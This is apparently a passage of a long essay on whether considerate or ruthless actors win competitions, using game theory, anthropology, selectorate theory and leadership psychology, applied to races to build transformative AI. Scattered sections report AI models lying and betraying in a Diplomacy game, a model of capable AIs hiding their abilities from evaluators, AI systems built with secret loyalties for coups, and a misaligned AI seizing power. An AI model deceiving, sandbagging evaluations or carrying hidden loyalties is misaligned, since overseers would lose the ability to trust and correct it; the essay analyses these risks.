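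Some goals also have an advantage because they are easier to check. Suppose two companies sell AI tutors. One wants subscriptions, which it can count every day, and the other wants children to understand fractions five years from now. The second company could train its tutor to maximise subscriptions and give the profits to schools, but its tutor would be as addictive as its rival's. Christiano worries that large organisations might similarly work best when they pursue something close to a short-term measure.

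Simple goals may also be easier to combine. Two companies that want only profit can merge and divide the shares, while a company devoted to patients and one devoted to farm animals have to agree on who decides what. Christiano suggests that such groups could divide the proceeds, hold a lottery for control or give each other a veto over certain uses. These arrangements work better among people who trust one another to behave decently, so the difficulty of combining different goals may not favour ruthless actors.

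Considerate actors spend some of their resources on things other than winning. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of all resources and puts everything into long-run influence, while people put in only a tenth of what they have. The AI's share of influence then rises to about 9%. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, which a majority might offset by taxing savers.

It matters a lot whether concern weakens considerate companies only once or repeatedly. Suppose ruthless companies start with 30% of total competitive strength. If the considerate ones lose 10% of their strength once, the ruthless share rises to 32%, but if they lose 10% in each of ten rounds and never recover the losses, it rises to 55%. Refusing to use certain methods looks more like the second case, because the same temptation keeps coming back. Christiano agrees that strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably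 break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. A majority can often do that, and it is usually better than copying.

### What agreement can repair

Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. For example, two countries build huge arsenals only because each fears the other's, though both would rather have spent the money on something else. An agreement that both can rely on solves this problem, and nobody has a reason to want it to fail.

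In the second case, holding certain values makes an actor less likely to win. For example, a company whose AI salesmen sell more by lying to elderly customers has no reason to sign an agreement to stop. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such a rival to cooperating with a leopard. His remedy is to prevent or restrict the competition, though he finds the amount of control this could require frightening.

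The same race can have both problems. In the earlier calculation with enmities of 1 and 0.5 and µ = 1, the more ruthless team A won 60% of races. Under a binding agreement on full safety, A would win only 50%, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.41 to 0.50 because its victories could no longer end in disaster. A would therefore accept the agreement. It would have much less reason to do so if the harm fell entirely on outsiders, so agreement is easiest to reach where ruthless methods also endanger the people who use them.

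### Four handicaps

Lying and breaking promises are the most familiar methods that a considerate actor refuses to use. In the board game Diplomacy, players compete to conquer Europe and form alliances that they can betray. A project by the media company Every tested 18 AI models on a version of the game. According to *AI Diplomacy*, the project's launch post on Product Hunt, OpenAI's o3 won by lying and betraying its allies, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus betrayed nobody even when it was losing. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* also reports that the Claude models kept collaborating when they needed to deceive to survive. These are the makers' highlights from a game designed to reward betrayal, so they illustrate the handicap of refusing to deceive but don't measure it. An honest AI company would face the same handicap if it and a rival promised each other to stop training for six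 months and the rival secretly carried on.

A second handicap comes from methods that themselves cause suffering. Suppose people have to look at thousands of pictures of abuse so that an AI system can learn to block such pictures. A ruthless company hires the poorest people it can find and makes them work twelve hours a day. A considerate company limits the shifts and pays for counselling, so it gets fewer pictures labelled for its money. It can't copy its rival and then use the advantage for better ends, because the work itself causes the harm. This handicap is probably small, since the cost of counselling is unlikely to decide who builds transformative AI. A larger one would arise if the fastest way to train AI systems made the systems themselves suffer, because a ruthless company could use that method without investigating whether it did.

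A considerate actor may also have vulnerable people to protect. If two states attack each other's computer networks, the considerate one has to use some of its best AI systems to keep hospitals running, while its rival lets its own hospitals stop working and defends only its data centres. Christiano notes that the side relying on machines can also be the more vulnerable one, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure that may be easier to destroy than a population. A ruthless ruler with AI workers might not need the hospital patients, but he would still need power stations and chip factories.

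Reflection takes time. A government that wants to know whether an AI air-defence system would fire on passenger planes may spend a year finding out, while its rival installs one without checking. Carlsmith notes that a less reflective actor can gain an advantage even while making mistakes by its own standards. Flexible influence is meant to avoid this delay by letting people win first and reflect later. They can postpone deciding what to do with what they win, but they have to decide whether a method is acceptable before they use it.

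In a comment on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai made the related objection that people can't copy a plan too complicated for them to understand, so an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano replied that users needn't plan in that much detail. They could tell an AI to make money and keep them in control of it, and the AI could work out how. This narrows the gap, but someone who wants to know whom the AI hurt still has to spend time checking.

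How much these handicaps matter depends on who the rivals are. When questioned after his talk, Carlsmith admitted that he was free to choose the rival values that would cause the most trouble. A real opponent may have scruples, or people it wants to protect. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems. It expects ruthless strategies to win among agents drawn at random from all possible intelligent agents, but argues that developers will explore only a tiny part of that range. The contest over AI likewise involves a handful of companies and governments, so one can ask what each would refuse to do.

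### Ruthless now, kind later

A considerate actor could try to escape all four handicaps by behaving ruthlessly until it wins and kindly afterwards. It could then make up for some of the harm it caused. For example, a company that overcharged hospitals for its AI could refund them with interest. But it couldn't bring back people who died because it skipped a safety test, or make leaked medical records private again.

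Ruthless methods also do certain harm for an uncertain gain. Suppose they raise an actor's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, the same doubling assumed earlier for the ten entrants. The actor does the harm every time but gains only in the extra 20% of cases. The methods therefore do more good than harm on average only if the benefit of this actor winning, instead of whoever would otherwise have won, is more than five times the harm. If its considerate rivals reason the same way, much of the extra chance disappears and each rival that adopts the methods adds to the harm.

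When the whole future is at stake, almost any harm passes that test. This is a good reason to distrust the test, because a founder who greatly overrates his own goodness would approve the same harms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the temptation in its test questions for AI models. In one question, a model can use a legal but ethically dubious strategy to gain resources and catch up with rival AIs. The answer that justifies the strategy by the greater good the model could do in the long run counts as misaligned. The scoring reflects the researchers' judgement and doesn't prove the argument wrong, but they understandably don't want an AI to find it convincing.

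Acting ruthlessly may also change the actor's values. In a company that lies to regulators for ten years, people who object will tend to leave and people who lie well will tend to be promoted. By the time the company wins, the staff who were supposed to make it kind may be gone. Carlsmith also worries that competition favours those who come to value power for its own sake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even a successfully aligned AI might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems. This is a warning rather than a finding, but the danger is plausible for people and organisations too.

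AI could make it easier to separate ruthless methods from the values they serve. Carlsmith describes a possible future in which AI assistants make money and fight wars for their owners, who then use the proceeds for whatever they care about. The owners could stay out of the fighting and perhaps keep their values intact, but they would also see less of the harm they had ordered.

Trust is a harder problem, because a ruthless actor would also promise to be kind later. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar difficulty in AI systems that can hide how capable they are. Let V be the value to an AI of continuing to run and η the chance that an evaluation detects the hiding. All highly capable AIs, aligned or not, hide their abilities if doing so means giving up less than (1 − η)V. If V is 100 and the chance of detection is 30%, they hide whenever it means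 giving up less than 70. Since they all behave the same way, observers can't tell which ones are aligned. The same would be true of considerate and ruthless companies that both lied to get ahead.

Rivals who expect no mercy will also race harder. If team A's conduct made team B as bitter as A, A's chance of winning would fall from 60% to 50% and the chance of disaster would rise from 28% to 50%. So an actor can lose some of the advantage its ruthlessness was meant to gain, even before customers or courts punish it.

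A binding promise would help if the actor made it early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that an AI may later be able to outthink the people enforcing its commitment, so the commitment is most likely to work if people secure it while they still have leverage. A human winner with powerful AI would pose the same problem. "Ruthless now, kind later" is therefore most convincing when money can repair the harm and the actor has already accepted a limit on its ruthlessness by giving others real power to hold it to its word.

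### Listing the winning methods

To judge a particular contest, list the methods that could decide it and mark those that a considerate actor would refuse. For two companies racing to build transformative AI, the list might start like this:

| Method | Would a considerate actor refuse it? | Could it repair the harm later? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying more chips | No | Little harm to repair |
| Overcharging hospitals | Probably | Mostly, with refunds |
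| Stealing a rival's designs | Yes | Partly, with compensation |
| Secretly breaking a promise to pause | Yes | Hardly, since trust is slow to return |
| Skipping tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Only if nothing goes wrong |
| Threatening to cut off a city's power | Yes | No, if it carries out the threat |

The next step is to estimate how much each method contributes to winning. If chips, money and skilled staff decide most of the contest, a considerate actor can copy nearly everything that matters. The best evidence for this would be careful companies keeping up with careless ones that have similar resources. But if the leader got ahead through stolen designs or broken promises, and rivals fell behind because they refused to use those methods, considerate actors are at a real disadvantage.

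People hide their worst methods, so the list will usually make a contest look cleaner than it is. It can also make considerate actors look weaker than they are if it counts every method they dislike as one they would refuse. A company may hate spying on a rival and still do it when it is three months behind. The methods it refused to use the last time it was losing are better evidence of its limits than its published principles.

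## When others can punish ruthlessness

A considerate actor may keep up with a ruthless rival without copying it if other people punish ruthlessness. A company that knowingly sells hospitals a faulty diagnostic program profits this year, but next year the hospitals will buy from someone else. Whether this deters the company depends on how much it needs next year's sales and whether the hospitals will still have other suppliers to choose from.

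### How repetition makes cooperation pay

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray without seeing the other's choice. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives the most common payoffs as 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, a player scores more by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and get 1 each.

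Now suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another, and that each player answers a betrayal by betraying in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who betrays gets 5 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least one half. At exactly one half, the game lasts two rounds on average and both choices are worth 6.

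The more a player can gain by betraying, the more likely another round must be to deter it. If a player has a single chance to gain 21 by betraying, the chance of another round must be at least 90%, and if the gain is 101, it must be at least 98%. Being first to build transformative AI might be worth many times a company's ordinary profits, so the prospect of losing customers could keep a company honest for decades but fail to do so once it has a chance to be first.

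The threat of punishment also fails if players know which round is the last. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium when players know the number of rounds in advance. In the last of ten rounds, neither player can be punished later, so both betray. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so both betray in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

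Retaliation also requires the victim to discover the betrayal. Suppose the victim discovers each betrayal with probability q and otherwise keeps cooperating. The same calculation then gives w ≥ 1/(1 + q), where w is the chance of another round. That chance must be at least 67% if the victim discovers half of all betrayals, and at least 91% if it discovers one in ten.

Finally, the victim must still be able to retaliate. If a betrayal leaves it helpless, the betrayer can collect 5 in every later round, which beats 3 in every round however long the game lasts. Repetition therefore gives no protection against a player who can disarm the others.

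### Tournaments and extortion

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Tit for tat won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a larger second tournament, even though all the entrants knew how it had won the first. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it came first overall because it did well with cooperative programs and lost little to the others, while ruthless programs did badly against each other.

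In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson published a result that was less encouraging for considerate actors. They found strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. An extortioner can use one to make sure that its gain above 1, the score for endless mutual betrayal, is three times its victim's gain. With the payoffs above, if the victim always cooperates, the extortioner betrays in four rounds out of eleven and gets about 3.7 per round, while the victim gets about 1.9. Refusing to cooperate would lower the extortioner's score but also the victim's own, so a victim who only wants a higher score gives in.

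Extortion is much less effective in a group. Two such extortioners who meet score only 1 each. Among people who always give in, extortioners would spread until they made up four ninths of the group. At that point they would meet one another so often that they scored no better than the people who gave in. Extortioners do even worse among people who reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated groups of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing well. All the players began as extortioners, but over time the groups moved to what Stewart and Plotkin call generous strategies.

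A generous player either gets the full reward for mutual cooperation or scores less than her opponent. She punishes betrayal, but mildly, and she loses more from the punishment than the betrayer does. For a generous strategy of the Press and Dyson type to hold out against every alternative in a group of N players, the opponent's loss must be at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of her own. That minimum is just over half in a group of 100 and four fifths in a group of three. In a group of two, no such strategy can hold out against every alternative. The formula assumes that scores only slightly influence whom people copy, but it is still a reason for caution about applying the encouraging result to a contest between two companies or two states.

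*Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), an article on competition law, describes how Stewart and Plotkin reran Axelrod's tournament with the new strategies included. Extortionate programs won the most head-to-head matches, but a cooperative program scored the highest total, ahead even of tit for tat. Whether ruthlessness succeeds in an AI race therefore depends heavily on whether the race rewards a high total or beating the nearest rival. A company that wants to earn money over twenty years needs a high total, but one that believes the leader will take everything will focus on beating its rivals.

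Experiments with people point the same way. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortioners hold out against punishment if they earn a bonus for coming out ahead. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* had people play against computer programs, and found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and the players knew that their opponent was a computer. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a machine that can't feel ashamed or lose its nerve. If so, an actor that bargains through an AI system might get away with demands that people wouldn't accept from a person.

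A victim can also refuse to change its behaviour to suit the extortioner. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" players can bring about fairness and cooperation, because an extortioner trying to raise its own score then does better by demanding less. This works only if the victim can withstand the losses from holding out. It is also harder in large groups. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out that one player among many has little control over the others, and that players make mistakes. If nine companies respond to a tenth company's cheating by cheating too, they also punish one another.

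### Coalitions of the weaker

Real groups can gang up on a bully, which players in a two-person game can't do. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm spent years collecting reports of this from small societies without chiefs. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) argues that people in these societies are equal because followers deliberately dominate anyone who tries to lead too forcefully, rather than simply because they are poor or always on the move.

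Most of this control is mild. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a man who has killed a large animal is supposed to say that he saw nothing much, and the people who help him carry it home complain that it is just a pile of bones. One of them told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a man who boasts will one day kill somebody. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit and hands out the meat, and hunters often swap arrows, so the best hunter doesn't always get that role. Boehm also retells the story of Inuttiaq, the religious leader of a small Inuit band, who began ordering people to stand during services. They obeyed at first, then more and more of them stayed seated until he gave up.

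If ridicule and disobedience fail, the group may expel the bully or kill him. Boehm lists cases from Australia, South America, southern Africa and the Arctic, and notes that a whole community can do this easily when a domineering man has no bodyguards or police.

In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm argues that gossip was essential to successful punishment, because theft and bullying often happen out of sight and the victims have to be able to tell the others. The group also had to be nearly unanimous, since a bare majority that attacked a man with loyal friends would start a feud. Hunting weapons made rebellion much safer, because a weak man with a spear could kill a strong one from a distance.

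The members of such a coalition don't need to be kind. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) describes a model in which everyone is selfish, wants to dominate and resents being dominated. Once they can gossip well enough, coalitions bring down one top individual after another, and quite suddenly everybody shares power. So selfish companies and governments competing over AI could hold a ruthless one in check, but they would be protecting themselves and not necessarily anyone else. The equality that Boehm describes is mainly among the adult men of a band, some of whom dominate their wives at home.

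Punishment of this kind also catches some types of ruthless people better than others. The primatologist Richard Wrangham believes that executions made humans less aggressive over many generations, though *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes his admission that nobody can work out how common they were. He thinks the men executed were hot-tempered bullies. A patient man who planned his harm and seemed friendly in public would have been much safer, and might have organised the killing himself. Innocent people were also in danger. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* notes that once a group could safely kill its strongest member, it could kill anybody, including someone thought to bring bad luck.

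It is uncertain how far all this describes our ancestors. Boehm used whatever useful reports he could find rather than sampling carefully. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* points to foragers who were far from equal, including societies on the Pacific Northwest coast that kept slaves. Boehm himself thinks that hierarchy can return quickly once people settle down and stop guarding against it (*Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, 2000). But the cases do show that weaker people can restrain a stronger one when they can talk freely and he has nobody to protect him.

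### Rulers and their supporters

Rulers of large states have bodyguards and police, but they need those people to obey. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the Bueno de Mesquita who developed the race model with Dziuda and Polborn) built a theory on this dependence. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

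The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader spends money. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in office. If he needs 1,000 army officers, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 10 million voters, he can give each only $100, and most would probably prefer clean water. So a leader who depends on many people has a selfish reason to provide things that benefit everyone, including people who voted against him.

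A leader who depends on a few supporters can treat everyone else very badly. Those supporters may not object, because if he needs 1,000 officers and can choose from a million candidates, each officer knows he is easy to replace. The theory's main book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, concludes that bad policies often help leaders survive, and autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders. Term limits must account for some of that gap, but Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson also attribute it to competition, since leaders who have to win support through good policy find it harder to keep their jobs.

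A leader's need for supporters therefore protects those supporters, but it protects everyone else only when the coalition is large. The theory is also hard to apply to dictatorships. A dictator may not know how many generals he needs until some of them refuse an order, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the two groups mean much if no working institution governs who takes over.

### What powerful AI could change

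An actor close to a decisive lead is like a player near the last round of a repeated game. Suppose two companies have kept a promise to share safety research for ten years, and one of them then expects to have an AI system within months that could shut down the other's computers. Its record of keeping the promise is weak evidence of what it will do next, because until now it stood to lose the other company's cooperation by breaking it. The other company can foresee this and may break the promise first, so cooperation could collapse well before anyone has a decisive lead.

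AI could also remove the need for helpers who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-enabled Coups* that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems can do these jobs, a small group might seize power with hardly any human cooperation. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition could shrink to the few people who control the systems.

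The report identifies three main dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and would obey orders a human officer would refuse. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and governments later buy, and those systems would work normally until the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and build weapons faster than anyone could respond. A seizure of power by any of these means might be very hard to reverse.

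These possibilities would remove most of the conditions that made Boehm's coalitions work. Spears helped because the weak could own them as easily as the strong, whereas only a few organisations can afford the largest AI systems. A man protected by machines doesn't depend on human bodyguards, whose neighbours can shame them. A ruler whose AI reads every message can find plotters while there are still only a few of them.

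The usual reply is that a plotter would depend on AI instead of on other people. A LessWrong commenter replying to *AI-enabled Coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to take over a country must trust it to hand over power afterwards. Humans couldn't easily keep the AI in check during the coup, so an attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. If the AI did hand over power, that would be good evidence that it was under control, but the plotter would get this evidence only at the end.

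That risk should worry a selfish plotter, just as earlier plotters had to worry that the general who captured the palace would keep it. But it is a weak deterrent, because the people most likely to try to seize power are those who overrate their control of the AI or expect to lose everything anyway. And if the AI does betray them, nobody else is better off.

How soon any of this could happen depends on which jobs AI takes over first. A ruler with robot soldiers still depends on his power-station engineers if they are human, because they could cut off the robots' power by stopping work. A company whose AI writes all its software may still need people to install its chips. The danger comes when the last group able to stop an actor loses that ability, even if millions of other people still have jobs.

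### What AI could add to punishment

AI can also make it much easier to catch cheats. Suppose the chance of another round is 75% and human inspectors discover one breach in five. By the formula above, the chance of another round would have to be at least 83% to deter cheating, so actors gain by cheating. If AI systems that search power bills, shipping records and satellite pictures raise the discovery rate to one in two, the required chance falls to 67% and actors no longer gain by cheating.

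AI could help companies check promises that they can't check now because checking would reveal secrets. Two companies that agree to stop training for six months could let an AI inspector read all their computing records and report only whether each had kept its word. Both would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, which would be just as useful to a ruthless actor in an inspector as in a soldier.

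AI might also make threats and promises more believable. A government that promises to cut off chip supplies to anyone who breaks a treaty may back down when its own companies complain. It could instead have an AI system enforce the cutoff and let other governments inspect the system's instructions. But an extortioner could use the same method, and in the laboratory people gave in to extortion from a machine. So credible commitment helps considerate actors mainly when they commit before the extortioner does.

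Punishing ruthlessness works best when several actors have AI systems of similar quality, because each can watch the others and none can be sure of escaping punishment. An actor with far better systems than the rest can hide its own cheating, detect everyone else's and find out who is planning to resist it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that would preserve some of the old checks. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order, and let outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties. They could also give several parts of government access to the strongest systems, so that a president doesn't have capabilities that the courts and the legislature lack. A military AI that refuses illegal orders would preserve a check that human officers provided before it replaced them. But the people with the most to gain from removing these refusals may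 also be in charge of training.

### Judging whether punishment still works

The best sign that others can punish ruthlessness is a recent case in which a powerful actor did something ruthless, others found out, and it lost something it badly wanted to keep. Losing a third of its engineers would count if it couldn't replace them with AI, but a fine of two days' revenue doesn't count for much. What happened to the people who did the punishing also matters, because if a company reported a rival's theft and then lost its government contracts, the next company will probably keep quiet.

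If regulators need two years to bring a case and the leader expects to be beyond their reach in one, the law no longer deters it. Punishment is more likely to work if the leading actors still sign long contracts, worry about their reputations and invest in relationships that would be useless to a company that had already won. It is less likely to work if they talk as though only the next two years matter, or if AI systems controlled by one person are replacing people who could refuse an order.

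A lack of visible punishment is hard to interpret. Boehm noticed that anthropologists could live with a band for a year or two without seeing anyone put down a bully, because would-be bullies knew what would happen and behaved themselves. An AI industry without scandals might be equally well controlled, or people might be unable to discover its scandals or act on them. One way to tell is to look at how people respond to small offences. Inuttiaq's band, for example, ignored his orders to stand rather than waiting until he gave more dangerous ones.

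## What studies of leaders show about who gains power

The economist Friedrich Hayek and the historian Lord Acton both thought that bad people end up in power. Hayek argued that certain political systems promote them, and Acton argued that power itself makes people worse. Psychologists have since tested both ideas, but mostly on students and office workers and rarely on people who command armies.

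### Hayek and Acton

Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, was answering people who believed that thugs had come to run Nazi Germany by accident, and that decent people could run the same kind of state for everyone's good. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that plans the whole of society can't wait for a majority to agree on one plan. Power therefore goes to the largest group whose members agree closely enough to impose theirs.
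2. The worst people in a society are the likeliest to form such a group. Educated people disagree too much, gullible people will join anything that propaganda repeats often enough, and hatred of an enemy unites people more easily than a positive task does.
3. Once the group governs, its leader needs helpers who will carry out any order. Jobs in the secret police or a concentration camp repel people with scruples, so readiness to do bad things "becomes a path to promotion and power".

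The third step describes a selection effect that arises largely because considerate people don't apply for the jobs. Hayek quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought that people who dislike power were about as likely to hold it as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation. Hayek also describes some pressure on leaders themselves, since he expects that any totalitarian dictator will soon have to choose between ignoring ordinary morals and failing.

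Hayek gives no evidence that educated people are harder to unite, and German doctors joined the Nazi party in large numbers. The third step of his argument is more convincing because it follows from what the jobs involve. It also limits his claim, since he expects unscrupulous people to do better in a society moving towards totalitarianism, not in every company or parliament. An AI company mostly needs people who can write software and raise money. His argument would start to apply if the company promoted people for being willing to deceive safety inspectors.

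In April 1887, Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy whom he considered far too gentle with the popes behind the medieval Inquisition. In this letter, published in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, he refuses to give rulers the benefit of the doubt because "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." That remark describes an effect of holding power. His next sentence, which is quoted less often, claims that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence but no authority. If they are bad before they have authority, some process seems to select bad men for greatness.

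Acton supported this with a list of rulers' crimes, including the story that Elizabeth I asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. The list can't separate the two processes because it includes no comparison with people who never ruled, or with the same rulers when they were young.

### Personality before the career began

*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) tested whether disagreeable people are more likely to gain power. Disagreeableness is a lasting tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. The researchers used personality tests that American students had taken for extra course credit, then contacted the same people about 14 years later to find out how much power they had at work.

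The first study had 457 participants, whose average age was 38 by the end. They reported how much influence they had over decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in their organisation. Anderson and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait was related to power, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The estimate was 0.25 for extraversion, which covers being sociable and assertive, and 0.045 for disagreeableness (margin of error −0.04 to 0.14). Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones.

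The second study covered 214 other graduates and combined their own reports with ratings from 540 of their coworkers. Extraversion had an association of 0.24 with success, and disagreeableness had one of 0.02. In the terms of the Price equation, the covariance between disagreeableness and success in these workplaces was close to zero.

The coworkers' ratings also suggest why. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Psychologists usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

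| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | With disagreeableness as a student | With extraversion as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Helping and caring about others | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Building useful alliances | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more and helped them less. Both intimidating and helping colleagues were associated with having more power, so the two differences roughly cancelled out. Extraverted people did somewhat more of everything associated with power, including intimidation.

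Researchers who study status often call the first of these routes dominance and the last one prestige. Joey Cheng and colleagues reported in 2013 that both can work among strangers solving a problem together, with some people gaining influence because the others fear them and some because the others think they are competent. Among Anderson's graduates, power correlated about twice as strongly with competence as with intimidation. That counts against a purely ruthless strategy, though a person can be both competent and intimidating.

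Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people reached powerful jobs about as often as agreeable ones. They take a fairly gloomy view of this result, because disagreeable people should do worse than average if organisations picked leaders for the good of the group. So the colleagues of a selfish person do seem to punish him, but only enough to cancel what he gains through intimidation.

### Psychopathy and narcissism

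Disagreeableness is a mild trait, so psychopathic tendencies, which include feeling little for other people, provide a stronger test. Psychologists measure these tendencies in ordinary people with questionnaires. Most people score low, and hardly anyone would qualify for a diagnosis. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples from earlier research and found that people with more of these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Bosses, colleagues, subordinates and the leaders themselves rated effectiveness (Iowa State University, 2018), so the effectiveness finding relies on opinion.

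Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders. In women, these tendencies made almost no difference to who became a leader, but went with poorer ratings afterwards. The effects also didn't rise or fall steadily with the level of psychopathy. In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level may be best for a leader's performance, because some boldness helps in a crisis, while recklessness and nastiness harm the rest of a leader's work.

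"Psychopathy" covers several traits that have little to do with one another in a contest for power. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, found a correlation of 0.13 between total psychopathy and the number of leadership positions a person had held. The correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance but only 0.05 for coldheartedness, the trait closest to a lack of concern for others' welfare. Confidence seems to have been the main thing that helped, and a considerate person can be confident too. Because the survey measured traits and leadership at the same time, it can't rule out that holding leadership positions makes people bolder.

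Narcissism shows a similar pattern. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no better at leading, and that extraversion could explain why they rose. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) reports that leaders were on average more agreeable and less Machiavellian, meaning less cynical and manipulative, than other people. When the analysis included all the traits together, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who led. The Machiavellianism result calls for some caution because it comes from a questionnaire, and manipulative people have good reason to hide the trait in their answers. *Personality and leadership* (2002), which combined 73 samples, found a correlation of 0.08 between agreeableness and leadership, so agreeable people had, if anything, a slight advantage.

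Recent work hasn't changed this picture much. Durham University's *Professor Susanne Braun explores the dark side of leadership* (2026) summarises seven articles and concludes that dark traits can help a career by making people look confident and decisive, but that problems show up later. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research in organisations, stresses that the results depend on the setting. *Manifestations of dark personality traits in work contexts* compared occupations in Spain and Chile and found no differences in harshness, impulsivity or coldness. However, four of its six groups had fewer than ten people, so it could easily have missed real differences.

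Ruthless people may also be more eager to seek leading roles. Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* describes research from Singapore and the United States in which people with dark traits were drawn to such roles in business, politics and law. If so, the candidates are more ruthless on average than the public, even before anyone is selected. A study of graduates who mostly want ordinary careers would show little of this self-selection.

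### Does power change people?

The best-known experiment on Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt is also one of the weakest. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo had students act as guards and prisoners at Stanford, and within days some of the guards became cruel. Recordings later showed that his staff had coached the guards to be tough. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC, without the coaching. Their guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners overthrew them.

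More careful experiments suggest that power changes people in different directions. *Cheating at the Top* reviews research in which power made people act more on what they already felt. For example, students who kept track of what others owed them used power selfishly, whereas students inclined to help others didn't. The paper itself found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did.

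Wanting power, like having it, has mixed effects. Earlier studies found that people with a strong desire for power shared less money with other players. But *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game depending on social presence* found that arousing this desire could make people more generous, depending on the presence of others, in a game where one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Someone who wants power also wants a good reputation, at least while other people's opinions still matter.

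Anderson and colleagues also measured personality at the end of the 14 years, and disagreeableness still wasn't related to power. If promotion had made people much more disagreeable, the two should have been related by then. The data therefore give little support to their suggestion that powerful people's nastiness may come from their position. But a department head in her late thirties has a boss, a human resources office and colleagues who can leave, so the finding may not apply to the popes and kings Acton was writing about.

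Laboratory experiments give students power for only minutes, so they can't test the effects of ruling a country for decades. Acton could therefore be right that absolute power corrupts, even if ordinary power has no effect on average. If power mainly strengthens traits people already have, even a small tendency for ruthless people to gain power would lead to larger differences in conduct afterwards.

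Some evidence suggests that personality is more strongly related to how people use power than to whether they get it. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combined 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership. In *No Regard for Those Who Need It*, subordinates saw supervisors with more psychopathic tendencies as more self-serving, with a correlation of 0.24. Both figures are well above the 0.13 for holding leadership positions, though differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. A selection process that takes little account of these traits can therefore still lead to considerable harm.

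### Choosing one in a million

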